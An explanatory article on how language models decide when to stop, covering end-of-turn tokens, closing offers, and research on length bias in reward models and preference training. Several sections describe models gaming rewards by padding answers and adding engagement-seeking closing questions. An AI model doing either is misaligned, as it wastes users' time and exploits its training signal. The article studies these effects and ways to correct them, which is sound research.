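# Training language models to stop: answer length, closing offers and ending conversations

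## How a language model stops

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Where a reply ends depends largely on how developers trained the model, and research since 2023 has found that common training methods can make replies longer than the reader needs. Stopping halfway through an answer is just as bad for the user as writing three times too much. Two related questions are whether a finished answer should close with an offer of more help, and whether a conversation that has run its course should end.

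### The end-of-turn token

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), a typical vocabulary has on the order of ten thousand tokens, with a single token for most common words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around the model then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

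A language model's vocabulary includes an end token, which stands for no text. When the model produces this token, the software stops generating and hands the turn back to the user. For example, Baptista and colleagues gave a model with 3 billion parameters a riddle about a man who travels the same road on two days, and told it to reply only Yes or No. The model produced the word "Yes", then the end token. When they also asked for a step-by-step explanation, the same model produced a wordy argument based on the intermediate-value theorem, although a two-sentence explanation exists.

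Early chat models often ended their turns with the end-of-sequence token from their first stage of training, where it typically marks the end of a document. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead added a separate end-of-turn token after each utterance, to avoid any meaning the older token already had. Many papers use "EOS" for either token.

The end-of-turn token is a candidate for the next token like any other. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) attributes its higher probability near the end of an answer to the training data, in which complete answers often finish with a summary or concluding phrase, followed by the end-of-turn token. A model's "decision" to stop is shorthand for the selection of this token over others and doesn't imply intention.

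A reply can also end because something outside the model cuts it off. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page for developers who build on Claude, lists the labels that show why a reply ended. One label means that the model ended its turn. Others mean that the reply reached a length limit set by the developer, contained a string the developer had chosen as a stop signal, or filled the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. Anyone who measures stopping has to separate these cases, because a reply cut off at 500 tokens shows only that the model had not stopped by then.

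### What a small change in probability does

If the end token has the same probability p at every step, the chance that a reply is exactly n tokens long, counting the end token, is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p, and the expected length is 1/p. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the chance of continuing at each step only from 99% to 99.5%, but it doubles the average length from 100 tokens to 200. The share of replies longer than 300 tokens rises more than fourfold, from about 5% to about 22%.

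A well-trained model gives the end token almost no probability in mid-sentence and a high probability where the answer is complete. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) tracks this probability in models that write reports on chest X-rays, around the point where the reference report ended. Models with no specific training on the end token gave it little probability at that point, even after other training had improved the content of their reports. Training directly on the token produced a sharp peak in the right place. Giving the token extra weight reduced late endings further, but could also make reports end too early.

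In practice, training raises or lowers the end token's probability at points where a reply could plausibly stop. Under greedy decoding, the reply stops only if the end token is more likely than any other token. If the end token has a 40% chance after a complete answer and the most likely continuation has 35%, the reply stops. If training shifts six points from the end token to that continuation, the reply goes on every time, at least until the next plausible stopping point.

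Models have stopped both too early and too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, describes a study of each problem. In 2021, Kulikov and colleagues studied translation models that gave short outputs too much probability and so stopped too early. In 2024, Yue and colleagues found that models trained on long image captions kept writing after they had covered everything relevant in the picture.

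### Three decisions

The end-of-turn token settles when a reply is over. Users, though, meet three different stopping decisions, and it helps to keep them apart:

- when to end the answer, meaning the part of the reply that meets the request;
- whether to invite another turn once the answer is complete, with a question or a proposal for further work (a closing offer);
- whether to end the conversation, so that further messages get no reply.

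Suppose a user asks at what temperature, in Celsius, water boils at sea level. The model writes "100 °C. Would you like to know how altitude changes that?" and then the end-of-turn token. The answer was complete after the figure, so the offer was unnecessary. The user writes "No, that's all. Bye." The model replies "Goodbye! If you ever want to explore the physics of boiling, which part interests you most?", which asks another question after the user has ended the conversation. A measure of length would miss nearly all of this, because the two replies total fewer than thirty words. A model can just as easily leave out the closing offer but stop too early. A user who asks for the five steps to reset a router may get only three, which makes the reply useless even though it contains no needless offer.

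An ordinary chat model cannot end a conversation. It can only write tokens inside a reply, and the surrounding software runs it again whenever a message arrives, so it must answer every message. Even an empty reply leaves the chat open. Anthropic documents that Claude sometimes ends its turn after two or three tokens with no content, typically just after an outside tool, such as a calculator, has returned a result. One common cause is a developer's program that adds text after each tool result. The history then shows the user speaking after every result, and Claude ends its turn to fit the pattern. Anthropic advises developers to fix the message format and, if that fails, to send a new message asking Claude to continue.

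To close a conversation, a model needs an extra action, such as a tool that some products now provide, and it has to learn when to use it. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) worked on this problem for models that imitate users. Earlier researchers had told assistant models to play the user, but those models rarely ended a conversation. Naous and colleagues added a new token that means the conversation is over and trained their models to produce it after the assistant's last turn, using about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. In logs like these, the user leaves, usually without comment, so there are no examples of the assistant leaving for a model to learn from.

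### Why stopping is a matter of alignment

Alignment, in AI research, means getting a system to do what its users and developers want. The plainest reason to treat stopping as part of alignment is that surplus text is wasteful. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) point out that longer replies take more effort to read and scroll through, use more energy, roughly in line with the number of tokens, and cost more when providers charge per token. They estimate that some tens of surplus tokens waste about as much energy as an LED bulb uses in a few seconds, so the energy matters only at scale. In a single chat, the reader's time is probably the larger loss.

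A less obvious reason is that keeping a user talking can fail to serve the user. Suppose a company tracks messages per session. The figure rises when an answer leaves out a step and the user has to ask again, or when the user accepts a closing offer of something they did not need. A user who got a full answer in one turn and left is counted the same as a user who gave up after one turn. Long conversations are often good, and someone practising Spanish may want an hour of it. But a company that trained its model to raise messages per session would also be rewarding an hour spent chasing a missing step.

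### How training sets the stopping point

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model. The training text includes the ends of many documents, but it teaches the model little about where a reply to a question should end. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

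The next stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and wrap them in a chat template, a fixed format of markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends. The model is then trained to predict the answers but not the prompts, and it learns to predict the end marker as part of each answer. In an exercise from Lambert, a base model with 1 billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and finishes each answer with the end token.

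Even crude changes can partly achieve this. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) left the base model Llama-2-7B unchanged and combined its probabilities with three hand-written rules. One rule slowly raised the probability of ending as the reply went on, another penalised repetition, and the third shifted the probabilities of 15 words. An automatic judge compared the results with answers from a fine-tuned version of the same model. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons on its own and 24.4% with the rules. The gain came from all three rules together, so it doesn't measure the effect of the ending rule alone, but a rule that made ending more likely regardless of the question was part of what made the base model behave something like an assistant.

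Imitation shows a model good answers without showing which of two answers is better. For that, developers turn to comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual sequence: the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, a person marks the better one, and developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score r. The scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula:

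P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores predict an even split between the answers. If one answer scores 1 point higher, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for length, so if the people comparing answers prefer longer ones for reasons other than quality, the scores will also reflect that preference (length bias).

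Then, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more probable. On its own, this would lead the model to write odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty and drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. In the exact solution, given by Rafailov and colleagues, the ideal trained model multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

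The solution shows that a small difference in reward can change where a model stops. Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, a complete answer and the same answer with one more sentence, and the starting model gives each 50% of the time. If the longer reply scores 0.1 higher and β is 0.1, the odds of the extra sentence grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the chance of stopping after the complete answer falls from 50% to 27%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.1 corresponds to people preferring the longer reply only 52.5% of the time.

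*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's influential version of the method, in which each episode ends after the model receives a prompt, writes one reply and gets its reward. The reward doesn't depend on what the user does next, so a closing question that makes a reply look attentive can earn its full reward even if the next ten turns waste the user's time. Lambert describes a newer kind of reinforcement learning that replaces the learned score with a check on correctness, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. It has become central to training models that reason at length before they answer.

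Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The objective is the same, because the change in a reply's probability since the starting model serves as that reply's reward.

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, including the end token, so preference training affects stopping even when no one intends it to. *TD-DPO* (2026) measures this effect in models for clinical dialogue about autism. After a complete reference answer, the end token was consistently less probable in the model trained with DPO than in the model trained by imitation alone. More of the DPO model's replies also never reached a 30% chance of ending in the stretch that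 followed. The domain is narrow, and the effect may not be the same size in general assistants. A modified form of DPO in the same experiments stayed close to the imitation-trained model at the 30% threshold, so learning from comparisons does not necessarily make a model less likely to stop.

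## Why preference training makes answers longer

Preference training can lengthen answers even when nobody wants longer ones. People and AI models that compare two answers tend to favour the longer one, usually by a small margin. A reward model trained on their choices often learns a stronger version of this preference, because length is much easier to detect than quality. Reinforcement learning then amplifies it further. Most of the evidence for these effects dates from 2023 and 2024. The best public reward models of 2026 behave differently, and on some tasks they score long answers too low.

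### What raters and AI judges prefer

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three public collections of comparisons. In WebGPT, where people compared long answers to general questions, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. In Stack, a set of technical questions where website users' upvotes decide the winner, the figure was 59.6%. It was highest, at 63.1%, in RLCD, a set of conversations with no human judges. In RLCD, a model writes both answers but is instructed to make one of them worse, for example by being unhelpful, and the other counts as the winner.

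The gap in length between preferred and rejected answers is also small. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, report that in a widely used set of conversations from Anthropic, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of about 8%.

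Developers can also have an AI model compare answers, and its biases then become part of the training data. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-4 on pairs of creative answers that a single model had written to the same prompt. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did so when the difference in word count was large. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, AI judges picked the longer answer about 60% of the time when the two differed by 40 to 100 words. The human judges favoured length slightly more than the AI judges did.

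AI judges differ in how much they favour longer answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), the small model Llama3-8B chose longer, copy-pasted answers far more often than Llama3-70B or GPT-4 did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models and found that most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases, so a judge can recognise an incomplete answer and still reward padding.

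### How length becomes a shortcut

A reward model is trained on which answer won, without being given the reasons. If those reasons are hard to detect, it learns to score answers by whatever easily detected feature goes along with winning. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on their three collections, starting from Llama-7B, and then scored sets of eight replies to the same prompt. The average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In WebGPT, the longer answer had won only 55.7% of comparisons, yet a correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in scores.

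To find out why, the team tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, confidence stayed near zero, so the model was learning little from them. When the model was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, whether or not the raters had chosen it. The model seems to have learned to prefer longer answers from a small set of easy pairs, then applied that preference everywhere.

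One remedy is to balance the data so that, for any given difference in length, the longer and shorter answers win equally often. In WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model then predicted the raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and close to chance. It had learned almost nothing about the raters' preferences apart from length. In RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing, so imbalanced data cannot be its only cause.

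The direction of the bias also depends on what raters judge. Short refusals are usually harmless, and when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with reply length. Reinforcement learning with that reward model did not lengthen replies.

### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits their choices gives the longer answer a lead of

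r_long − r_short = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

If reinforcement learning reaches its ideal solution, with a drift penalty of strength β, the odds of the longer answer become

new odds = old odds × e^(0.41/β)

If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1. The model now writes the longer answer about 98% of the time, although raters chose the shorter one 40% of the time. If the longer answer is the shorter one plus another sentence, the chance of an end-of-turn token after the shorter answer has dropped from 50% to below 2%.

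The result depends heavily on β. With β at 1, the trained model would reproduce the raters' 60/40 split. At 0.5, the odds of it writing the longer answer are 2.25 to 1, and at 0.05 they are about 3,300 to 1. The result also depends on how often the model wrote the longer answer before training. If it did so only 1% of the time, a β of 0.1 raises that to about 37%.

These numbers are illustrative. A real model can produce an enormous number of replies, and developers usually stop training well before the model reaches the theoretical optimum. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce language models that write at different lengths.

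### How much of the early gains came from length

Singhal and colleagues also trained language models against their reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for this purpose. Replies got longer in all three settings, and much of the gain in reward came from the added length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
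| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To estimate how much of the reward gain was not due to length, the team grouped replies by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward in each range before and after training. In WebGPT, replies of the same length scored hardly any better after training, so about 98% of the gain came from longer replies. The figure for Stack may understate the role of length, because its replies were already close to the length limit when training began.

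The team then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what the reply says:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward is highest when the reply reaches a target length L, which ranged from 120 to 250 tokens depending on the dataset. Models trained on this reward beat the starting model about as often as models trained on human or synthetic preferences did.

The judges in these comparisons were AI models that may have been biased towards length, but that cannot fully explain the results. When the team sampled eight WebGPT replies from the starting model and kept the longest, these replies averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty made the difference, because repetitive filler would have moved the model far from its starting point, so it had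 to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate from training on length alone fell to 53% in WebGPT and 51% in RLCD, but barely changed in Stack.

Four changes to reinforcement learning helped only partly: a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, rescaled rewards, a direct penalty on length, and leaving long replies out of training. Wherever training worked, replies were still longer than the starting model's. The best result was on WebGPT, where rescaling the rewards cut the average reply from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter replies won 49% of comparisons against the standard version. Penalising length or leaving out long replies often stopped the reward from rising at all.

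Changing the comparisons sometimes worked better, though no method worked in all three settings. With balanced data, the Stack model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before any preference training, and beat the standard version 57% of the time. In RLCD, the same method produced shorter replies that won only 44% of the time. Another method added pairs in which an answer to the question asked is preferred to a good answer to a different question. This cut the WebGPT reward model's correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35 without reducing its accuracy, but in RLCD it led to even longer replies that won less often.

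### The same effect without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also lengthened answers in early tests. Singhal and colleagues saw average length rise from 100 to 164 tokens in WebGPT, from 203 to 248 in Stack and from 59 to 68 in RLCD.

Park and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the Anthropic conversations and the Reddit summaries. Its answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β gave longer answers, as the formula predicts. In the conversations, most of the increase happened within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when replies were already almost twice as long as those of the model trained by imitation alone.

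The preferred answers in the training data are only 5% to 8% longer, which doesn't obviously explain such a large overshoot. Park and colleagues examined the reward implied by DPO's changes to each reply's probability. Length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in this reward on answers the trained model had written itself. The reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training data, so a developer who checked only those would have seen almost no bias.

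*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead traces the problem to the method's objective and offers a proof that its optimisation is sensitive to length. Training can change more token probabilities in a longer reply. The two explanations are compatible. Park and colleagues' results come from one small model and two datasets, and they don't show how large the effect is in current assistants.

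### Reward models in 2026

Reward models have changed since those experiments. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public ones. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the model that then led RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. The other two are a model from the research institute AllenAI and an older one from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa.

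To separate length from correctness, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the team kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then rewrote the correct solution at much greater length. The short correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the long correct ones 477. Each reward model had to score the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the short version and then with the long one. A reward model unaffected by length would succeed equally often with both.

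| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model has the usual bias toward long answers. It could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it scored the correct solution higher 84% of the time when it was also much longer. The four newer models are biased toward short answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the results suggest that this overcorrected. AllenAI's model scored a shorter, wrong solution above a long, correct one 44% of the time. A language model trained to maximize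 such scores could learn to leave out steps that a student needs.

The newer models give long text lower scores in some tests but not in others. On RewardBench2, scores tended to rise with length for all five models, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. Those figures mix answers to different prompts, and some prompts need longer answers. Reinforcement learning depends more on how a model scores different replies to the same prompt. For general instructions, with 64 replies per prompt, the correlations were between 0.07 and 0.13 for the Skywork models, −0.06 for AllenAI's and 0.17 for DeBERTa. For mathematics problems, the correlations for all four newer models were within 0.03 of zero.

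The comparable figures in 2023 were 0.55 to 0.72. The comparison is rough because the prompts and models differ, but the drop is large. With a good public reward model, the pressure towards longer answers now looks much weaker, and it varies with the task. A low β can still amplify the remaining pressure. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores. On RewardBench2, preferred answers scored an average of 10.7 points higher than rejected ones under Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 points higher under AllenAI's model, so the same β would restrain training much less with Skywork's model. These results don't show how the private reward models behind commercial assistants behave.

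### Where the bias sits inside a reward model

Fein and colleagues also looked inside the five models. A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and a final step converts these into a score. The team averaged the final-layer activations for long correct solutions and for short correct ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction p, a particular combination of activations that changes as a solution becomes more verbose. With p scaled to length 1, they removed it from the activations h of each new answer before the model computed its score:

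h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

Removing the direction p needs no retraining. It almost eliminated DeBERTa's preference for long solutions and closed most of the gap in three of the four newer models, while their accuracy on short solutions changed by less than one percentage point. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to rule out chance. Removing p changes the scores, so the direction doesn't only record length but also affects the reward.

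In a separate test, the team used a simple classifier to tell long solutions from short ones based on the same activations. For AllenAI's model, the classifier scored 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After the team removed a single direction, the score fell to 0.509. For the smallest Skywork model, the score after removal was still 0.770, so that model must encode length in several directions. In most of these models, then, length bias lies largely in one direction of the final layer. But the same technique could not remove the models' tendency to agree with users' mistakes without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The results also do not show which earlier layers compute length or which training examples caused the bias.

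The practical benefit was modest. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and essentially all of the gain came from DeBERTa. For general instructions, the team computed a new direction from other answers instead of reusing the one from mathematics, because the choice of examples affects how well the correction works.

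### When longer answers are better

Longer answers are often preferred because they contain more of what the reader needs. In those cases the preference isn't a bias, and a reward model that ignored length would lose useful information. Lamparth and colleagues accept that length is partly a sign of quality. But a rule that holds on average can still do harm in individual cases. If longer answers are usually better for complicated questions, a reward model may also favor them when someone asks for the boiling point of water.

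A preference for longer answers is evidence of bias only to the extent that the study controls for quality. The Fein experiment has a strong control because both versions of a solution reach the same correct answer, but this method works mainly in subjects with checkable answers. Even there, two correct answers can differ in quality, and a reader may reasonably dislike a 477-word solution to a school math problem. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* has no such control and acknowledges that the longer answers may have been better.

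Medicine allows a partial check because experts can list what a safe answer must contain. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than rejected ones but tended to score lower on the criteria most important for safety. The extra length evidently did not make the answers safer, though it may have improved them in other ways.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly with practising lawyers. They used different prompts to have Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three levels of quality. In the original comparisons, the better document was also longer 99.3% of the time, so it was unclear from the lawyers' choices whether they valued quality or length. The team therefore kept each "excellent" document and generated a longer version of the weaker one. Twelve lawyers who had already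 seen the original pairs judged 300 of the altered pairs. Their preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part Q, which stays the same when the lengths are reversed, and a part L, which changes sign:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

This gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the excellent documents' advantage was associated with length. The share not associated with length could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%. L also isn't a pure measure of bias, because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, and regenerating a document can change its quality in ways unrelated to length.

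## Removing length from the reward

A correction for length bias must stop rewarding padding while still rewarding complete answers. Researchers have subtracted a length penalty from the reward score, edited the preference comparisons, redesigned the reward model and changed the DPO objective. Most of these methods shorten answers, but several also make the reward model worse at identifying when a long answer is the right one.

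### A price per token

The simplest correction takes the score r from an existing reward model and subtracts a fixed amount λ for each of the reply's L tokens:

r′ = r − λL

Subtracting a penalty of λ per token needs no new data and leaves the reward model unchanged, but λ is the same for every question. Suppose one user asks for the capital of Australia. One word is enough, but a biased reward model scores a version with 40 tokens of padding 0.4 points higher, so the short answer wins only if λ is above 0.4/40 = 0.01. Another user asks how to appeal against a parking fine, which takes about a page to explain. The full answer has 600 tokens and scores 3 points more than a 100-token answer that leaves out the deadline, so it wins only if λ is below 3/500 = 0.006. No value of λ gives both users the better answer, and any value between 0.006 and 0.01 gives both the worse one.

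In the ideal solution to reinforcement learning, the penalty multiplies a reply's probability by e^(−λ/β) for every extra token. With λ at 0.01 and β at 0.1, ten more tokens cut the reply's odds by 63%, whether those tokens are filler or state the deadline.

Developers can also include the length term when training the reward model. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) models each score as a quality part plus a length part, ρL, and includes the length part in the training loss so that the quality part is less likely to learn the effect of length. The coefficient ρ is again the same for all questions.

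Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when a simple length penalty shortens replies. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a recent Skywork reward model using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. As the penalty rose, the average reply shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. On TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%.

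The model's stated confidence rose over the same range, from 0.80 to 0.84, and became less reliable as a predictor of whether an answer was right. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging because expressing doubt takes extra tokens. That explains the higher confidence better than it explains the lost accuracy. Losing more than a quarter of the correct answers for a 17% cut in length was a poor trade, though the experiment covers one small model and one reward model.

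Correcting the reward model seems to work better than penalising length afterwards. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tested two versions of a regulariser, an extra training term meant to stop the reward model from relying on length. Both outperformed an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

### Separate heads for quality and length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two final layers, or heads, instead of one: the first scores quality (r_Q) and the second length (r_L). Training still uses ordinary comparisons, and the sum of the two scores has to predict which answer won. Two extra losses push the heads apart:

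length loss = |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

orthogonality loss = |W_Q · W_L|

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, and W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. The length loss is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The orthogonality loss makes the heads use different directions in the activations. A quality head whose weights were all zero would satisfy the orthogonality loss, so the method also fixes the size of the weights. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only r_Q for reinforcement learning.

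Chen and colleagues trained the reward model on about 22,000 human comparisons. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Language models trained with the quality head also did better than those trained with an ordinary reward and a tuned length penalty. When eight college students compared replies of similar average length from different models, they preferred the ODIN versions.

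But a reward model whose scores have no correlation with length can still score a longer answer above a shorter one that people preferred. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary reward model gave it the higher score 39.3% of the time and ODIN did so 45.4% of the time, still less than half.

Later tests were less favourable. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained ODIN on the WebGPT comparisons, and its accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary reward model. The correction also carried over poorly to new data, as ODIN's correlation with length was −0.07 on WebGPT but 0.23 on Anthropic's conversations. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reported a similar problem with a different method. On RM-Bench, a standard test set, an ordinary reward model's correlation with length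 was 0.533, and the best method in the comparison reduced it only to 0.468.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

In real comparisons, longer answers usually say more, so a reward model can't learn from them whether the extra content or the extra length caused the preference. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, made pairs that separate the two. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was at least one length band longer, out of five, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites keep the content and change the length, such as by adding filler, cutting repeated sentences or changing the format, while others keep the length and drop a necessary detail, replace a fact with a wrong one or otherwise change the content.

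The rewrites that keep the content can be used to test a reward model for length bias. If the model scores a long answer A above a short answer B, but scores B higher once A is cut to B's length with its meaning intact, then length decided the original choice. Kim and colleagues counted a pair as biased if the choice flipped in more than half of such comparisons. With OpenLLaMA-3B as the reward model, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) were biased. Most pairs flipped either almost always or almost never.

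For each biased pair, the team trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also trained it to prefer an original answer to a rewrite of the same length with worse content. The final set had about 412,000 pairs.

The effect is clearest in comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. When users preferred a clearly shorter answer, the original reward model scored that answer higher 24.9% of the time, and the retrained one did so 49.3% of the time. On the original RewardBench, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Random guessing would score 50% on either test. Retraining removed a strong preference for length, but it did not give the model much ability to judge content.

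The language model trained with this reward nevertheless improved on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2% and its unadjusted rate from 28.5% to 32.6%, while the average length of its answers fell from 2,048 characters to 1,118. The gain is surprising because the reward model performed close to chance. Some of it may come from ending sooner. Singhal and colleagues similarly found that a reward based only on length could improve a model.

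The method also depends on the rewrites preserving the content. Kim and colleagues checked this with a classifier, but they trained it on the same rewrites, labeled by the type of rewrite they had requested. The classifier rejected fewer than 1% of the rewrites. The corrected preferences came from the reward model's own choices at equal length, so a human check of a sample would have strengthened the evidence.

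### The shape of the bias

A plain penalty assumes that every extra token earns the same undeserved reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured the relationship instead. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model and leaves its bias in place. A second, much smaller network f then receives nothing but the number of tokens in each answer and learns to track the reward model's scores as closely as it can:

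fitting loss = −|ρ(r, f(L))|

Next, the reward model trains again on the comparisons, with an added term that pushes its scores away from whatever length alone can predict:

debiasing loss = Bradley-Terry loss + |ρ(r, f(L))|

The two networks take turns, eight training steps each, so that the curve keeps up with the bias as it changes.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line for answers under 100 tokens. Beyond that it flattened, and in some cases it sloped slightly downwards. A correction with a single slope can therefore penalize long answers too much. Suppose padding adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A 400-token answer has 1 undeserved point, but a penalty of 0.01 per token takes away 4. The answer ends up 3 points below what it deserves, and a language model trained on that score learns to stop too early.

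Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models by having each one pick the best of eight replies. The win rates below are adjusted for length and measured against the model trained by imitation alone.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: win rate | Qwen2.5-7B: tokens | Gemma2-9B: win rate | Gemma2-9B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 148 | 62.9% | 179 |
| Length penalty | 69.2% | 144 | 62.7% | 158 |
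| ODIN | 71.4% | 115 | 63.5% | 168 |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 125 | 66.7% | 123 |

With Qwen, FiMi-RM chose slightly longer replies than ODIN and still had the higher win rate, so the shortest selection wasn't the best one.

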